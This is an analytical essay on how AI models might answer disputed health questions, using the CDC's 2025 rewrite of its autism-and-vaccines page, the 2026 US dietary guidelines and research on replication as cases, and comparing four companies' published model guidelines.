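The CDC rewrote its page *Autism and Vaccines* on 19 November 2025. In the new version, the agency says that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim" because studies haven't ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and a note saying that the heading remained only because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. A chatbot that retrieved only the heading would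 get the opposite message from one that retrieved the first paragraph.

According to Good Morning America, the health department told ABC News that the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". Medical bodies disagreed. In Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025), the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics said that more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people had found no link. The American College of Physicians' joint *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025) called the idea of a link outdated and disproven.

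The CDC is right on one point, that independent reviews in 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Most of the direct research concerns the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, and the CDC concedes that reviewers rate the evidence against a link with MMR as strong. A model that described every vaccine as equally well studied would therefore overstate the evidence.

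No vaccine could meet a standard that required studies to rule out any increase in risk. In 2019 the Danish epidemiologist Anders Hviid and colleagues reported on about 657,000 children. Autism was 7% less common among those who had received the MMR vaccine, with a plausible range from 15% less common to 2% more common. That result makes an increase of 10% very unlikely, but it can't exclude an increase of 1%, and a study ten times larger would still leave a tiny increase possible.

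The CDC is also much less strict with evidence that suggests a link between vaccines and autism. It dismisses the MMR studies partly because observational research can't prove causation, then cites a correlation over time between autism diagnoses and aluminium in vaccines as a reason to investigate. A large Danish study found no increased risk of developmental disorders with more aluminium from vaccines, but the CDC picks out its finding of a 67% increase in Asperger's syndrome among children born in certain years. If there is no real effect, researchers who make 40 comparisons should expect about two significant results by chance, one of which will probably look harmful.

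The page has changed little since. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency replaced the note about the Senate agreement with one stating that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of more than 300 autism researchers, replied that much is known about the causes, which are mainly genetic. The page also still cited a 2010 hepatitis B vaccine study that its publisher had retracted in May, according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*.

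On 10 August 2026, President Trump ordered a reduction in recommended childhood vaccines. The order doesn't mention autism directly, but Trump publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism cases. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that the health department's own research had still produced no evidence of a link. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many paediatricians no longer send families to the CDC for information and some now write their own guidance.

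There is hardly any record of how chatbots handled the change. *Updated*, an evaluation on the website Wichita Liberty made with "research assistance from Claude AI", concludes that the old wording was accurate and the new wording contradicts decades of research. It's unclear how much of that conclusion came from Claude. How chatbots respond to such a change matters because most models in Schuster and colleagues' tests favoured government sources. Researchers could test this by asking several chatbots about vaccines and autism, giving some the old page and others the new one, and comparing the answers.

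### The 2026 dietary guidelines

The US dietary guidelines published in January 2026 are a less clear-cut case. The National Law Review reports that they raised the recommended daily protein from 0.8 grams per kilogram of body weight to between 1.2 and 1.6. For a 70-kilogram person, that is an increase from 56 grams to between 84 and 112. The guidelines keep the limit on saturated fat at 10% of calories but highlight foods rich in it, such as red meat and whole milk.

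These recommendations are hard to follow together. On 2,000 calories a day, the limit is about 22 grams of saturated fat. Three cups of whole milk and a tablespoon of butter contain about 21 grams, which leaves almost nothing for meat. CSPI, a consumer advocacy group, argues that the advice on animal protein, butter and full-fat dairy undermines the limit. A model that deferred to the guidelines would have to choose between the limit and the advice on these foods.

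The government also had two scientific reports. An advisory committee reviewed the evidence and recommended more plant protein and less red meat. The departments of health and agriculture set much of its advice aside and commissioned another review, HHS and USDA's *Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*, which lists what they accepted and rejected from the committee's report. They write that they chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that the reviewers revised their work after peer review. But Stanford Medicine's *2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines* notes that one of the administration's main objections to the committee was its attention to health equity, which is not an objection to what the studies found.

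The American Society for Nutrition's *ASN seeks transparency on the scientific process behind the new Dietary Guidelines* welcomes the advice to eat whole foods and limit added sugar, but warns that departing from the usual review process undermines confidence. In a more critical letter, described in CSPI's *Health and science professionals question scientific basis of 2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines*, 210 researchers, doctors and dietitians complain that the government rejected most of the committee's recommendations.

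A model should scrutinise the critics' claims just as closely. The American College of Cardiology's *How Do the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines For Americans Measure Up* (2026) advises doctors to emphasise plant protein because it has "demonstrated greater health benefits" than red and processed meat. Under GRADE, much of the evidence for that comparison would be low certainty, as it was for NutriRECS. If a model faults the government's advice for lacking trial evidence, it should also point out when cardiologists' advice relies on cohort studies.

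### Can replication supply the answers?

Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, argue that yes-or-no replication verdicts can't reliably separate findings that hold up from findings that don't. Psychology's replication results may therefore not be the more objective answer key they seem to be.

Buzbas and Devezer start from the fact that no replication copies the original exactly. Laboratories recruit different people, translate questionnaires and run sessions in different rooms, and each version of the experiment has its own chance of success. They use ρ for how much these chances vary, from 0 if they are all the same to 1 if every version either always succeeds or always fails.

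First they consider a series of *m* replications that all share one set of choices. More replications then reveal the success rate for that version, but not for the finding in general, just as reading one thermometer 50 times won't reveal that it runs hot. The series is worth only as much as this number of exact replications:

effective number = *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With 50 replications and ρ = 0.15, the effective number of independent replications is about six. If the versions didn't vary, a finding that replicates 80% of the time would usually succeed in 70% to 90% of 50 attempts, and one that replicates 20% of the time would usually succeed in 10% to 30%. With ρ = 0.15, these ranges widen to 46% to 100% and 0% to 54%, so they overlap. At ρ = 0.10, SCORE's 274 replications would be equivalent to about ten independent ones.

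That last figure assumes that all 274 replications share one underlying success rate. Buzbas and Devezer accept that real projects are closer to a second model, in which every team makes its own choices and reports one verdict. The effects of those choices then average out, and all 274 replications count towards the average. The verdicts can't show how much the chance of replicating varies between findings. SCORE's 55% could mean that every finding had a 55% chance of replicating, or that 55% were certain to replicate and the rest were certain to fail.

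Under the first possibility, nobody could tell the findings apart, and under the second, a perfect forecaster would always be right. Human forecasters ranked SCORE's claims much better than chance, so the truth must lie somewhere between the two, but nobody knows where. If half the findings had a 70% chance of replicating and the other half 30%, a forecaster who knew every finding's chance would have a Brier score of 0.21. That would miss the Predicting Replicability Challenge's target of below 0.20, so a model's disappointing score may partly reflect luck in the replications.

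Buzbas and Devezer's main example also shows a way around the problem. In Many Labs 4, 17 laboratories with 1,578 participants tested whether writing about their own death makes Americans prefer a pro-American writer to one who criticizes America. Only one laboratory replicated the original result. From the spread of the effects, Buzbas and Devezer estimate that the average chance of a positive effect is between 36% and 77%, which is too wide a range to settle whether the finding is replicable. But the average effect was about 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 1.29 in the original study. The original effect was therefore almost certainly far too large for the conditions these laboratories tested, whatever another laboratory might find.

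Buzbas and Devezer agree that replications are useful for estimating effect sizes. Researchers could therefore ask models to predict an effect's size and a plausible range instead of a yes or no. They could also repeat some claims several times to measure how much the results vary.

### Four ways for a model to answer

Since every answer key has weaknesses, developers have to decide what a model should rely on when a user asks about a disputed claim.

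A model could defer to official bodies, which have staff, published procedures and sometimes data that nobody else can see. The US drug regulator knew about the antidepressant trials that never reached a journal, so a model that followed the regulator would have done better than one that relied on every published paper. The company that makes the model also has no mandate to set health policy for millions of users. But a model that follows an agency will also repeat advice that changes for political reasons. It would have begun casting doubt on vaccines in November 2025, without any new study to justify the change. It also needs a rule for choosing between agencies when those of different countries disagree.

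Expert consensus is harder for one government to change than official advice. On vaccines and autism, a model that followed medical societies and autism researchers would have kept giving the right answer. On red meat, there is no consensus to follow, and a letter with many signatures doesn't create one. A consensus can also be wrong. In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of high-risk infants to avoid giving them peanuts until age three. A trial published in 2015 found that about 17% of high-risk children who avoided peanuts were allergic to them by age five, compared with about 3% of those who ate them regularly.

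A model that weighed the studies itself could have found how little evidence supported the peanut advice. For a claim from last month's news, there may be no official position or consensus, so weighing the studies may be the only option. But models aren't yet reliable judges of evidence. The best one in the original MedEvidence study reached the reviewers' conclusion 62% of the time, and models often treated weak evidence as evidence of no effect. A selective choice of studies can also mislead them. The CDC's new page looks like a careful appraisal, with dates, references and quotations from respected reviews, and a model that weighed only the studies listed there could reach the wrong conclusion.

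The fourth option is to report the disagreement and how strong each side's evidence is. This works well for red meat, where the user's own values should affect the decision. For vaccines it can easily create false balance, since two paragraphs of equal length suggest two equally good cases. The model also has to judge the strength of the evidence before it can report it, so unreliable appraisal is still a problem.

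A sensible policy would combine these approaches. The model should report official recommendations, because a parent may need to know which vaccines a school requires, but keep them separate from what the studies show. When official advice changes, the model should check whether new studies prompted the change. It should also compare its own reading of the studies with the views of independent bodies in several countries. If it disagrees with all of them, it should assume it has probably made a mistake.

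If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, a model following this policy would answer that large studies have found no link, that this evidence is strongest for the MMR vaccine, and that the CDC changed its wording in 2025 without new evidence of harm. For a question about red meat, it would explain that eating less may slightly reduce the risk of cancer and heart disease, but that the evidence is of low certainty and expert panels disagree about whether the change is worthwhile.

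### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, comes closest to this policy. The January 2026 version says Claude should be even-handed where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. But it adds that this doesn't license "false balance, or cowardice about uncomfortable truths", and that Claude should generally speak plainly where the evidence is clear. It also says that seeking the truth can mean disagreeing with experts.

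OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, similarly told them to describe significant views fairly and give each view attention in proportion to its factual support. Under that rule, a model would mention the CDC's new position but give it less than half of the answer.

Google's guidelines for its Gemini app give more weight to consensus. Under these guidelines, Gemini should avoid harmful inaccuracies, including medical information that conflicts with scientific or medical consensus or with evidence-based practice. This is clear guidance on vaccines but helps little with red meat. In 2025, xAI published instructions telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Distrust of the media doesn't help a model when a government agency and a medical society disagree.

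All four companies' rules depend on the model recognising when evidence is clear, when a claim is well substantiated or when a consensus exists. A model that mistakes a selective list of references for a fair review could try to follow any of these rules and still give a parent the wrong answer.
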